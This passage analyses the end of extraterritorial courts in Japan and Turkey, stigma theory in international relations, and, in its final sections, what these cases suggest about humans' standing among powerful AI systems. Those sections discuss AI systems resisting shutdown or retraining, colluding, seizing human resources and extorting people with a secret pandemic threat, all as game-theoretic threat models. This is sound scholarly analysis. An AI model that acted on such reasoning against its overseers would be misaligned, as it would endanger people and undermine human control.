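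Hostility to Islam is easy to find in European writing about Ottoman law. Hornby described judges who twisted a sentence of the Koran to suit the case. Lord Cromer, who had run Egypt for Britain, mocked Muslim scholars for trying to reconcile sacred law with the twentieth century. In 1916 Gökalp worried that as long as the sultan was both head of state and leader of the Muslim community, Europeans could accuse the state of favouring Muslims and keep the capitulations for ever.

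It is harder to show that religion decided the outcome. These writers objected to religious law as well as to the people who practised it, so their remarks support the legal explanation too. Persia, another Muslim state, had its own capitulatory rights in the empire. Turkey was more uniformly Muslim in 1923 than the empire had been in 1856, and it kept a caliph, whom many Sunni Muslims recognized as their religious head, until March 1924. If Islam had been a fixed barrier, the Allies would not have given way when they did.

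Religion may have mattered more by giving outsiders a reason to intervene. Russia claimed the right to protect Orthodox Christians in the empire, and France claimed the right to protect Catholics. The Treaty of Berlin also let the powers oversee reforms in several provinces. This turned a dispute about courts into one about who would control the population and the land. The powers had no comparable claims over Japanese subjects.

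### What holds for both Japan and Turkey

In *Legal Positivization and Sovereign Recognition*, a student paper comparing Japan with the Ottoman Empire, Adébo and Tahir (2026) conclude that legal reform alone cannot account for the different results. They distinguish changes in institutions from changes in how Europeans perceived them. European perceptions probably helped Japan, since British officials thought its reforms more promising than those of other Asian states. Perceptions explain less about the outcome at Lausanne, where the Allies gave up their own courts in Turkey while remaining openly sceptical about Turkish ones.

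Japan also had more to bargain with. In 1894 it could offer foreigners the right to live and trade outside the treaty ports, which they had wanted for decades. The Ottomans had already let foreigners own land in 1867, so they had less to offer in later talks. They also faced several powers with territorial ambitions and local clients, while Japan could reach agreement with Britain first and expect most of the others to follow.

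A narrow version of the military explanation fits both cases best. In each, the old privileges had become hard to enforce against a government that might repudiate them or had already done so. Francis Bertie of the Foreign Office made this point about Japan in January 1894, before Japan had won a major war. The Turks had declared the capitulations void in 1914, and by the end of 1922 they had an army that could defend that decision. The broader claim that a state must first prove itself in battle fits Turkey but not Japan's treaty with Britain.

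Legal reform influenced the terms on which Western governments gave up extraterritoriality. It gave them something to ask for and a way to defend the concession at home, and it helps explain why Japan had to wait five years while Turkey had to accept advisers. But Western governments did not require the new legal system to be complete, or tested by foreigners, before they agreed to the change.

Great-power rivalry helped the Ottoman Empire gain formal membership and affected how long it lasted, but it does not explain the timing of Britain's treaty with Japan or of the Lausanne settlement. Racial and religious prejudice may have made Japan and Turkey wait longer than a European state would have, but it cannot explain why the wait ended, because neither country had become white or Christian.

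## Stigma and status anxiety after admission

By the end of 1923 Western governments had given up their courts in both Japan and Turkey, which made the two countries the legal equals of Britain and France. In *After Defeat* (2011), the international relations scholar Ayşe Zarakol argues that their inferior status outlasted this change. She thinks states that joined a Western order late became unusually sensitive about their rank in it, and that this shaped their foreign policy long afterwards.

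### Outsiders and their stigma

Zarakol takes part of the theory from the sociologist Norbert Elias. In *The Established and the Outsiders* (1965), Elias and John Scotson described a community near Leicester where long-settled working-class families looked down on newcomers with similar jobs and incomes. The older residents knew one another, ran the local clubs and spread unflattering gossip about the newcomers, some of whom came to accept it. *States as outsiders*, a chapter of Zarakol's own book, argues that relations between states have often followed this pattern. European states had settled the rules before other states arrived, so they could treat their own habits as normal.

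Zarakol also draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Stigma* (1963) examined people whom others discredit for some attribute, such as a disability or a criminal record. Stigmatized people have usually grown up with the same expectations as everyone else, so they tend to feel shame as well as resentment. Zarakol treats labels such as "uncivilized" and "backward" as stigmas that a state's leaders know about and partly accept. In *How the East Learned to Live with the West*, a 2015 review of Zarakol's book, Stuenkel points to her evidence that even non-Western critics of the West believed their own civilizations had fallen behind.

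In a short piece that Zeringue (2011) published on a books blog, Zarakol argues that stigma affects modern nation states much as it affects individuals, because these states have institutions that create collective memory. This is her answer to the objection that states have no feelings. She also expects countries that escaped colonization to respond differently from former colonies, because it matters whether a country was stigmatized before or after it built a modern state.

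### Three responses to defeat

Zarakol compares Turkey from 1918 to 1938, Japan from 1945 to 1974 and Russia from 1990 to 2007. All three had been empires outside the original European system of states, and their rulers had deliberately adopted its standards. She studies the years after a major defeat because governments could change direction then. She predicts that they would prefer policies that satisfied their wish for status, and would find them easier to sustain.

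Gavrilis, in *After Defeat*, a review and interview with the same title as the book, describes what she finds:

- **Turkey** tried to remove the stigma completely. Its government abolished the caliphate, replaced the alphabet and turned away from the East. In March 1937 British newspapers praised it as the most peaceful country in Europe.
- **Japan** corrected part of the stigma. It gave up militarism for trade and prosperity, but its leaders wanted a modern Japan that was more than a copy of the West, and hoped to export their model to the rest of Asia.
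- **Russia** briefly tried openness and cooperation with the United States and the European Union. Economic crisis and vague European promises weakened the pro-Western politicians, and their rivals then rejected the stigma and made a virtue of opposing the West.

Russia differs from the other cases because no Western power ran consular courts there. It had extraterritorial rights of its own in the Ottoman Empire and was already a great power in the nineteenth century. If its leaders still felt like outsiders, the unequal treaties cannot be the only source of that feeling.

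Zarakol also thinks Western governments gave Russia the benefit of the doubt for longer than they gave Turkey or Japan, and rewarded it for doing less. This might mean they also ranked outsiders against one another, but Russia's nuclear weapons gave them another reason to be patient.

### What interest does not explain

Zarakol's best evidence that status anxiety drove Westernization is Turkey's reforms. Turkey carried out most of them in the 1920s, when it was fairly isolated from Western countries and the Soviet Union was its only powerful friend. A government that cared only about security and wealth would have Westernized when it needed something from the West. Turkey's promises at Lausanne can explain its new legal codes, but changing the alphabet brought it no ally or loan. The main alternative explanation is domestic, since the reforms also weakened religious leaders who might have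 opposed the new republic.

The Japanese case is less clear. In *The children*, her chapter on Japan, Zarakol accepts that seven years of American occupation and then the Cold War limited the country's options. She argues that these limits do not explain why Japan made and kept to some unexpected choices, or why it worried about its international stature as much as before the war. But American protection made a small army much less risky, and trade made Japan rich, so ordinary interests explain a good deal of its policy.

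A London School of Economics reviewer found that Zarakol's theoretical chapters dealt mostly with stigma and made her argument less clear. Defeat itself may also explain some of what she attributes to stigma. All three of her countries had lost badly, and she includes no defeated state without the stigma. West Germany would be a useful comparison because it also gave up militarism after 1945 and joined Western institutions, but nobody doubted that it was European. Stigma would have to explain how Japan's choices differed from West Germany's.

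The theory also predicts that sensitivity will outlast its cause. Zarakol compares two thin people of the same weight, one of whom used to be obese, and says they will see the world differently. In the interview with Gavrilis, she gives the example of Michael McFaul, an American ambassador who called Russia "a wild country". She thinks the remark set off defensive reactions that went back centuries and made it easier for the Kremlin to vilify him.

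In the book's *Introduction*, Zarakol recalls the attacks on the Turkish novelist Orhan Pamuk in 2006, the year he won the Nobel Prize. Pamuk had told a Swiss newspaper that he was willing to discuss the Armenian genocide, partly to defend Turkey against the suggestion that it could not face its past. Many Turks saw this as treachery, and prosecutors charged him with denigrating "Turkishness" but later dropped the case. The reaction fits the theory, but nationalists in many countries turn on writers who criticize their country abroad.

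### Claiming superiority over neighbours

Zarakol's outsiders mostly compare themselves with higher-ranking states, but Kim (2024), in *Status Hierarchies and Stigma Shifting in International Relations*, argues that they also compare themselves with lower-ranking ones. Kim builds on Adler-Nissen (2014), who distinguished three responses to stigma in *Stigma Management in International Relations*. A state can accept the stigma and correct its behaviour, deny that it is different from its critics, or turn the stigma into a source of pride. Kim adds "stigma shifting", in which a state seeks the approval of higher-ranking states while claiming to be better than lower-ranking ones in the area where it feels discredited.

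Kim expects this only from states that are anxious about a stigma, can plausibly claim to belong to both the higher and the lower group, and feel threatened by the lower one. Japan meets these conditions. It is the only Asian member of the G7 group of rich democracies, but China's economy has overtaken Japan's, and by some measures South Koreans now live better than the Japanese.

To test the idea, Kim reads Japanese leaders' speeches, press briefings and reports to the United Nations in three areas where Japan has a poor reputation and so should be least likely to claim superiority. In each, Kim looks for signs of anxiety, appeals for Western approval and disparagement of Korea or China.

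The most striking case is colonial redress for the "comfort women", most of them Korean, whom Japan forced to provide sex to its troops between 1932 and 1945. In 2015 the Japanese and South Korean governments declared the issue "resolved finally and irreversibly", reportedly without the victims' consent, and agreed not to criticize each other over it at the United Nations. A new Korean president later dissolved the foundation that Japan had funded under the deal. Japanese officials then accused Korea of breaking a promise to the international community, and cited American and UN praise for the agreement. Abe Shinzō, the prime minister who had made the deal, wrote in his memoirs that Japan had gained the "moral high ground".

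The nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011 damaged Japan's reputation for technical skill. In 2019 Korea objected to Japan's suspected plans to release wastewater from the plant into the sea. Japan's embassy in Seoul began posting daily radiation levels for Seoul, Tokyo and two cities in Fukushima Prefecture, which were similar. It promised to keep providing information "based on scientific evidence". When Japan began the release in August 2023, it relied on a favourable report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it later accused China of spreading groundless claims.

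Kim's last case is order making. Other countries had long seen Japan as a defeated aggressor, and some American politicians accused it of relying on the United States for its defence. Japan responded by promoting a "free and open Indo-Pacific", a vision of shared rules for the countries around the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It cast itself as one of the guardians of those rules and China as the main threat to them. Japan's annual diplomatic reports for 2021 and 2022 named the European Union as a supporter but left out Korea.

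If Kim is right, status anxiety can make a hierarchy more stable. A state that passes its stigma on to its neighbours needs the ranking to continue, because its claim to a high place depends on their ranking lower. Suzuki made a related argument about Japan's early imperialism, but Kim finds the pattern in a Japan without colonies.

The test is easier to pass than Kim suggests. Korea and China were already criticizing Japan over redress and the wastewater, and governments commonly respond to accusations by accusing the other side. China's growing navy gave Japan a security reason to organize other countries against it, and Kim acknowledges that Korea kept its distance from the Indo-Pacific plan to avoid offending China. Even the radiation comparison with Seoul could have been a simple way to reassure Koreans. We would need to know whether a Western government responds differently to similar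 criticism.

The source of Japan's stigma is also in doubt. In *Japan's Middle Power Ambitions and the Weight of History*, Shibata (2026) traces the country's lack of legitimacy as a regional leader to memories of the war, which China increasingly uses as a diplomatic tool. On this view, much of the present stigma comes from what Japan did after it won legal equality, and its Asian neighbours do more than the West to sustain the stigma.

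### How much the West matters

Stuenkel admires Zarakol's book but thinks it describes the international order as more Western than it is. India led the opposition to South African apartheid at the United Nations. The "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities, has African origins. China creates its own institutions, so it does not have to choose between joining the existing order and fighting it. Stuenkel adds that it is hard to prove that a wish for status, respect and acceptance drove any of these governments' decisions.

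These examples weaken Zarakol's claims about the present more than her account of Turkey, because they all come from decades after Turkey's reforms. A government can also help write international rules while worrying about Western opinion. Zarakol told Gavrilis that the West's prestige would outlast its material power but would not last for ever, and that rising powers might stop measuring themselves against the West within a lifetime. She is therefore treating stigma as the product of a particular period, which is a more modest claim than a general theory of states.

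A more basic objection is that all states compete for status. In *The Belligerent Bear* (2023), Røren estimates that the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their peaks were 300 to 400 times larger than deterrence required, and thinks each country wanted to be recognized as number one. Yet the United States had no stigma of backwardness to overcome. Western countries also face doubts about their loyalty. Stuenkel notes that commentators accused Germany of leaving the West when it refused to support intervention in Libya in 2011.

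Zarakol's best reply is that stigma affects whom people compare themselves with and in what respects. She remembers Turks treating even a snowstorm in Istanbul as proof that their country was less civilized than the West, a reaction that competition for rank would not produce. She also says that China knows and cares more about the United States than about India. This is weaker evidence, because the United States is so much more powerful that any government in Beijing would have to study it closely.

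### Status and war in three clubs

Many scholars have argued that states fight to raise their status, but few have checked whether fighting works. Jonathan Renshon measured a country's status by the number of diplomatic missions it hosts, and found that states gained status from fighting whether they won or lost. Steven Ward then found errors in the analysis. With these corrected, starting a war had no positive effect on status, and winning one had a weaker effect.

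Røren also criticizes the measure, because rich countries now have embassies almost everywhere, so an American embassy is weak evidence of its host's status. This criticism matters less for the embassies that the great powers opened in Tokyo after the war with Russia, when embassies were still rare.

Røren argues that a state's status varies among the several "clubs" it belongs to. Each club has its own view of what deserves respect, so the same war may raise the state's standing in one and lower it in another. He tests this on Russia's annexation of Crimea and invasion of eastern Ukraine in 2014.

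| Club | Main evidence | Russia's status after the annexation |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 544 opinion pieces from five American newspapers, 2010–2019 | Rose from fallen superpower to rival great power |
| UN Security Council | 29 meeting transcripts and six interviews with diplomats | Unchanged |
| G-8 | News reports of leaders' reactions, 2013–2020 | Fell, and the other members suspended Russia |

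Røren chose American opinion as a hard test of Russia's great-power status because American commentators had little reason to grant that status to an old adversary.

The finding complicates the arguments of Zarakol and Kim, who both tend to treat the West as one audience. Americans wrote the opinion pieces that raised Russia's rank, and the American government helped to remove Russia from the G-8. But newspaper opinion in one country is weak evidence about a worldwide club of great powers, and calling a state a dangerous rival is different from respecting it. In March 2014 Senator John McCain called Russia "a gas station run by a corrupt, autocratic regime". Zarakol can therefore accept that Russia gained rank by force and still maintain that it remained an outsider.

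### Legal and social recognition

One interpretation of this evidence is that legal reform, armies and bargaining won some states better terms within a hierarchy that never went away. Changes in Western criticism give this some support. Critics once described the same countries as insufficiently Christian or civilized, and later as insufficiently developed or democratic, much as one would expect from Anghie's "dynamic of difference."

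The other interpretation is that recognition has legal and social parts with different causes. Two episodes in Russian history support this. In the nineteenth century Russia had full legal standing but, if Zarakol is right, still lacked social acceptance. In 2014 its legal privileges helped preserve its position in the Security Council, while the G-8, an informal group, could suspend it within weeks. Japan also fits this interpretation, since it already had equal treaties in 1919 but failed to obtain a racial equality clause.

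The two parts also end differently. Britain could give up its courts in Japan by treaty because the old treaty had become hard to enforce, and British people did not have to change their opinion of the Japanese. No treaty could have required them to think better of Japan, or required the Japanese to stop caring what they thought. Park (2017), in *Sovereignty as Status*, finds that important strategic debates in Japan and South Korea have been about what sovereign autonomy means and how to achieve it, although both countries have long had it in law.

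The second interpretation explains more, but it leaves room for the first, because racial and cultural ranking may be the main cause of the social part. Zarakol's claims about double standards suggest a way to test this. She told Gavrilis that credit agencies downgrade non-Western countries more readily, and that a dispute like the one over the 2000 American presidential election would have permanently marked a developing country as an immature democracy. She gave no figures, but researchers could compare the credit ratings of Western and non-Western states with similar debts, growth and repayment records. If the non-Western states still had lower ratings, that would be good evidence of ranking.

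If the causes differ, a government that had rid itself of foreign courts could not assume that the same methods would earn it respect. Japan's victory over China in 1895 helped raise its rank among the Western powers, but its later wars in Asia left a stigma that its equal treaties could not remove.

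## Which factor would help humans among AI systems

Today humans decide what standing AI systems have, meaning whether anyone must treat their claims as binding. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them. If many AI systems became more powerful than people and dealt with one another as the great powers once did, humans would need standing among them. The position of humans might then resemble that of Siam or the Ottoman Empire.

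Several writers have proposed ways for humans to stay safe among AI systems, reasoning mostly from economics and game theory. They do not discuss Japan, Siam or the Ottomans, so any lessons about AI drawn from those cases are inferences, and they are weakest where AI systems would differ most from nineteenth-century empires.

### Rights as a basis for trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus mainly on AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. A company would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, yet both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In their example, peace gives each side a payoff of 3,000 and mutual attack gives each 1,000. If only one side attacks, it gets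 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A promise not to attack would not solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then supply a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. In the model, such an exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

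That total leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges required, but this is true only if the traders are very patient. If each exchange is worth less than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. Very frequent exchanges might lose little enough value to reach it. Peace would still depend on expectations, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that humans meant to cooperate.

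Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Here Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse at a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and needs half an hour to do her taxes gives up $500 by doing them, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would have reason to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and accept that rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

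Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* would work even if nobody wanted human labour any more. Private and state property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the Constitution, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans, who could live on rents and dividends.

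In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the host Daniel Filan objected that AI systems might rob only owners who produced nothing, so productive systems would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that productive systems would expect better ones to make them obsolete too, and would want to keep their savings when that happened. Even the most capable systems might need the labour of weaker ones, which could refuse to work for the same wages after seeing humans lose everything.

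Assadi also thinks giving AI systems property rights would encourage companies to build systems that share human goals, because only such systems would willingly hand over their wages to repay the cost of their training. Filan answered that a company able to build such systems could probably make them safe without giving them property rights. Assadi accepted much of this, but expects the values of later systems to drift from those of the first.

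The argument depends on many AI systems of differing ability entering the economy gradually. In January 2026 Assadi gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. In the interview Assadi estimated a similar risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that risk if they did not. These are personal guesses, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

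### Thompson's three safeguards

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI system that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. To get zinc, which humans own, the system must either buy it or steal it. Humans then decide whether to punish a theft. Thompson only ranks the outcomes; the numbers below are illustrative but fit that ranking.

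| What happens | AI system | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system trades | 3 | 5 |
| It steals and humans do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| It steals and humans punish it | −5 | −3 if punishment is cheap, −12 if it is costly |

The result depends on whether the threat of punishment is credible. If humans lose 3 by punishing a theft, they will punish it, because they lose 8 by doing nothing. The AI system expects this and trades, since trading gives it 3 and a punished theft gives it −5. If humans would lose 12 by punishing, they would rather put up with the theft, so the system steals and gets 10.

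Thompson then supposes that humans cannot punish the local system but can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local system can steal everything once, for 10, and then get 4 a round from what remains after people leave. Or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay, and get 7 every round. Let *d* be the present value to the system of receiving 1 in the next round. Stealing is worth 10 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*) and skimming is worth 7/(1 − *d*), so skimming is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.5 or more.

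A single system with no rivals might also hold back. People who expect to lose everything produce less, so theft reduces the system's later income. With the same numbers, it again prefers a moderate tax if *d* is at least 0.5. In the AXRP interview, Assadi tells a story that fits this reasoning, about an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese they had conquered instead of killing them and turning their land into pasture.

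In Thompson's last case, the system has only one chance to take anything. Humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. To get zinc, the system has to pay in advance, and it will if it cares enough about the later delivery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI system is short-sighted. But Thompson expects an AI system to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

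Apart from credible punishment, these safeguards assume that the system wants what humans will produce in the future. Refusing to work would not protect people from a system that wanted the land under their mines. Patience might even make things worse, since a patient system would gain more from replacing human workers with machines, an option the model leaves out. Thompson briefly considers a system that needs nothing from humans and suggests people could pay it to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

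### A rule of law without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems would not have to protect human property to protect their own, since they could respect one another's property while taking ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he steals from people.

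Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems might not need to guess at each other's intentions either, because they could inspect one another's minds or jointly build a new system to represent them all. Humans could not join such a deal because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that property law could keep humans in charge of most of the world's resources. They compare this to a city where the law gives most property to mice and requires the human residents to obey them. That arrangement would not last, though nobody could predict exactly how it would end.

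Assadi thinks AI systems are unlikely to keep property rights only for themselves, partly because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems that run on them, and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. Assadi also argues that the main reason people don't trade with animals such as ants is that they cannot explain an offer to them, whereas AI systems can talk to humans. Filan is less reassured, and suspects that very advanced systems might think humans understand their economy little better than ants understand ours.

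Another objection is that rights would not remove the motive to harm people. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI systems with legal rights would have less reason to deceive humans. A critic objected in the comments that such systems would still look for ways around the remaining rules. A defender of the essay answered that people with conflicting goals mostly coexist, and that an AI system of roughly human ability would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it turned to theft or violence. The critic replied that a system with property might gain still more by secretly starting a pandemic, despite the risk of getting caught. If it made the threat openly, humans might agree to pay, but this would be extortion, and the system could soon demand more. The defender's answer works well for AI systems that courts can punish, but for those beyond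 the courts' reach, the critic's example closely resembles an unequal treaty, which one side also signed under threat.

### Courts that both sides would use

Legal reform helped a weaker state when its government could offer foreigners courts they might trust, or at least a believable plan to create such courts. Humans would start with an advantage that Japan and Turkey lacked, because the legal system is already theirs and AI systems entering the economy would at first depend on it. If courts enforced AI systems' contracts even when this cost humans money, the courts could build a record for later, stronger AI systems to examine.

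Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. AI systems might have to accept monitoring, for example, and could lose money or permission to trade if they bought weapons or improved their own abilities without human oversight. Only a system with something to lose would care about such penalties, so they think rights must come first. They would grant those rights no later than when AI systems could put up a serious fight.

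An early settlement might not hold once power had shifted. Strong sultans granted the capitulations as favours, but these became burdens as the Ottomans weakened. Salib and Goldstein see a similar danger in granting AI systems rights too soon, since humans might find it very hard to withdraw them, but they think granting them too late is riskier. The foreigners' privileges also lasted while the rules that had kept some cases before Ottoman judges gradually eroded. If a settlement gave rights to both humans and AI systems, likewise only the terms that the stronger side wanted might last.

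Part of Salib and Goldstein's own argument supports this worry. They doubt that AI systems would believe a human promise of protection alone, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because humans would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return. A promise by stronger AI systems to protect humans who had nothing to offer would be hard to believe for the same reason.

Assadi thinks a shared legal system is the deciding factor. Even without one, conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948. Tasmania, where British settlers killed or removed almost all the native people, comes closest to total dispossession. The settlers and the Tasmanians shared no legal system, and according to Assadi the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate for them.

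The Cherokees are a harder case for this view. They had made treaties with the United States, taken up modern farming and adopted a government similar to the American one, yet President Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even from the American point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers. That may be right, but it did not get the Cherokees their land back. Filan also drew the lesson that if each AI system had even a small chance of breaking the rules, one eventually would, and the others would then have less reason to follow the rules. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another.

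The history of extraterritoriality gives humans a reason to keep AI systems under the same courts as people from the start. If AI systems settled disputes with people in their own forums, those forums would work much like consular courts. People might also struggle to understand the rules. Assadi says this need not matter, since a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon leaves his property alone. But the ice cream seller lives under a human government that can punish Amazon, so the comparison would not hold if AI systems also ran the government.

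### Catching up as Japan did

A weaker state could secure recognition without being able to win a war. Britain gave up its courts in Japan partly because it could no longer easily enforce its old treaty rights there. Humans might also protect themselves by ensuring that an attack would harm the attacker. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems tried to seize power, since the loss would hurt the systems far more than it would hurt people.

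Such a device could work only while humans could still disrupt the chip supply. It might also save people's lives without making anyone honour their claims. Similarly, Ethiopia kept its independence after Adwa but later had to accept French jurisdiction.

Japan went further and closed much of the gap. Forty years after American warships opened the country, it was buying battleships from British yards. It could hire foreign engineers and train its own officers, and the Japanese were mentally capable of mastering what Europeans knew. The gap between humans and AI systems would lie partly in the minds themselves. AI systems can copy themselves and work around the clock, and their designers can keep improving them.

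Salib and Goldstein hope that devices linking brains to computers might help people keep up with AI systems, and expect AI systems to invest in these devices if improved humans could do useful work. Assadi adds that humans would only need to remain able to take part in the economy, not to match AI systems. Filan doubts that people would be as easy to upgrade as AI systems, because engineers can design AI systems for easy upgrading, while brains did not evolve that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think augmenting humans enough to compete with superintelligence is unrealistic, but suggest that humanity could hold back AI and work on augmentation instead.

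Japan could also choose its suppliers, buying French ships and taking French advice when Britain was unhelpful. Humans trying to catch up with AI systems would probably need AI systems to design their defences, and would have to trust at least some of them. Japan's route looks like the least promising for humans unless people slowed AI development first.

### Would AI systems compete for humans?

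Rivalry helped a weaker state when a great power wanted something from it and feared that another might get it first. People could be in this position if AI systems competed for their labour, land or business, as Thompson's rival systems do. Governments could also avoid the most-favoured-nation clause, which was one of Japan's handicaps. If each AI system could automatically claim the best terms any other had obtained, none would have much reason to make the first concession to humans.

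However, the Western powers competed for Ottoman territory for decades while agreeing that Ottoman judges should not try Europeans. AI systems might stay united even more easily. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of one system with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and Thompson accepts that collusion would leave humans with no exit. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people, but still to hide information from one another and have trouble binding their future selves.

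Open rivalry between AI systems would also be dangerous, since buffer states, which lie between rival powers, were more likely than other states to cease to exist. One system might seize people's resources just to stop a rival from getting them. Fleeing to a rival also works best if each system controls its own territory. If the systems all shared the same land and power supply, people might have nowhere to go.

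Humans would still have property to sell even if their labour became worthless. Salib and Goldstein warn that selling it would keep the peace only until AI systems had acquired the resources they wanted. Siam, too, could cede only a limited number of outlying provinces, but it used the time it gained to finish its legal codes. People who sold land or shares to AI systems would also gain time, but it is unclear what they could build in that time that the systems would value.

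### Conduct or kind

A state could change its laws but not its people's ancestry. If AI systems granted standing for good conduct, humans could earn it by keeping agreements and refraining from violence. Good conduct would not help if AI systems granted standing only to each other, just as it cannot help the hen in Yudkowsky and Soares's example keep her eggs.

The historical record gives them some support and counts against Assadi's claim that weaker AI systems would defend humans for fear of being next. Belgium, Greece and Switzerland were small states with reason to worry about the great powers, yet they shared in the system of foreign courts in the Ottoman Empire or China. Japan ran such courts in China and Korea even after it had closed the foreign courts on its own soil. These states apparently trusted the distinction between members and outsiders to protect them. Weaker AI systems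 might feel just as protected by a distinction between AI systems and humans.

Assadi's possible answer is that AI systems would know that more capable ones were coming. Belgium had little reason to expect that Europeans would class it as uncivilized, but an AI system could expect to become obsolete within a few years. Whether it would then side with humans depends on where it expected the next line between recognized and unrecognized groups to be drawn.

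Assadi also asks why a conflict should set all AI systems against all humans when mixed groups could form just as easily. Assadi worries that denying AI systems any rights would create that split between AI systems and humans. Assadi compares this to slave revolts, citing Haiti in 1804, when its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

People's treatment of animals is a more discouraging precedent. Filan pointed out that animals seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered that a stronger kind of mind might one day treat humans the same way. On this view, humans could improve their chances by treating AI systems well, and a campaign of violence against AI would badly damage those chances.

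European beliefs about racial superiority were false, and Japan's courts and ships were evidence against them. AI systems, however, could be right that humans are slower and less capable, which weakens the comparison with race. They would still not have to conclude that humans' claims matter less, since people do not usually discount the claims of retired workers. But Assadi hesitates to rely on that example because humans have special norms about the old.

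Hymans's two-step model, in which norms decide who is eligible for recognition and interest decides when it comes, suggests how the four factors might combine. Humans have the most influence over norms now, while they train AI systems and write the laws that will govern those systems. This makes shared law the most promising factor. The Cherokee and Ottoman cases suggest that it would last only if AI systems kept some interest in upholding it, which might come from rivalry, a need for human labour or the fear of being next. If a single system came to dominate, rivalry and that fear would disappear, leaving only a need for humans or a wish to protect them.

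### Living with second-class standing

If humans survived without equal standing, their lives could range from comfort to slavery. Thompson argues that even an AI system that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what they produced. But this motive would give it no reason to care for people too old or ill to work, or to let anyone leave.

Assadi expects a much better outcome, in which humans live off their investments while AI systems earn high wages and come to own most of the world's property. Some people would still lose their property in wars and revolutions. If humans denied AI systems all rights and ended up fighting them, Assadi thinks humans might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were due but with something.

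Wealth would not determine the outcome when an AI system injured someone. After the *Normanton* sank, Japan's government could only take its complaint to British courts. People with second-class standing might likewise have to take their cases to AI systems, under rules that AI systems had written, and accept the decision.

Even people who lived well might feel the stigma that Zarakol describes in states that joined the Western order late. People surrounded by faster and more capable AI systems could come to see their own judgment as inferior and hand over decisions without being forced to.

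Foreign courts eventually closed in the five states that negotiated an end to them, when the stronger side found its privileges hard to enforce or wanted something in exchange for giving them up. If AI systems kept growing more capable, they would be able to enforce unequal terms more easily each year, and would probably need less from the people living under those terms.
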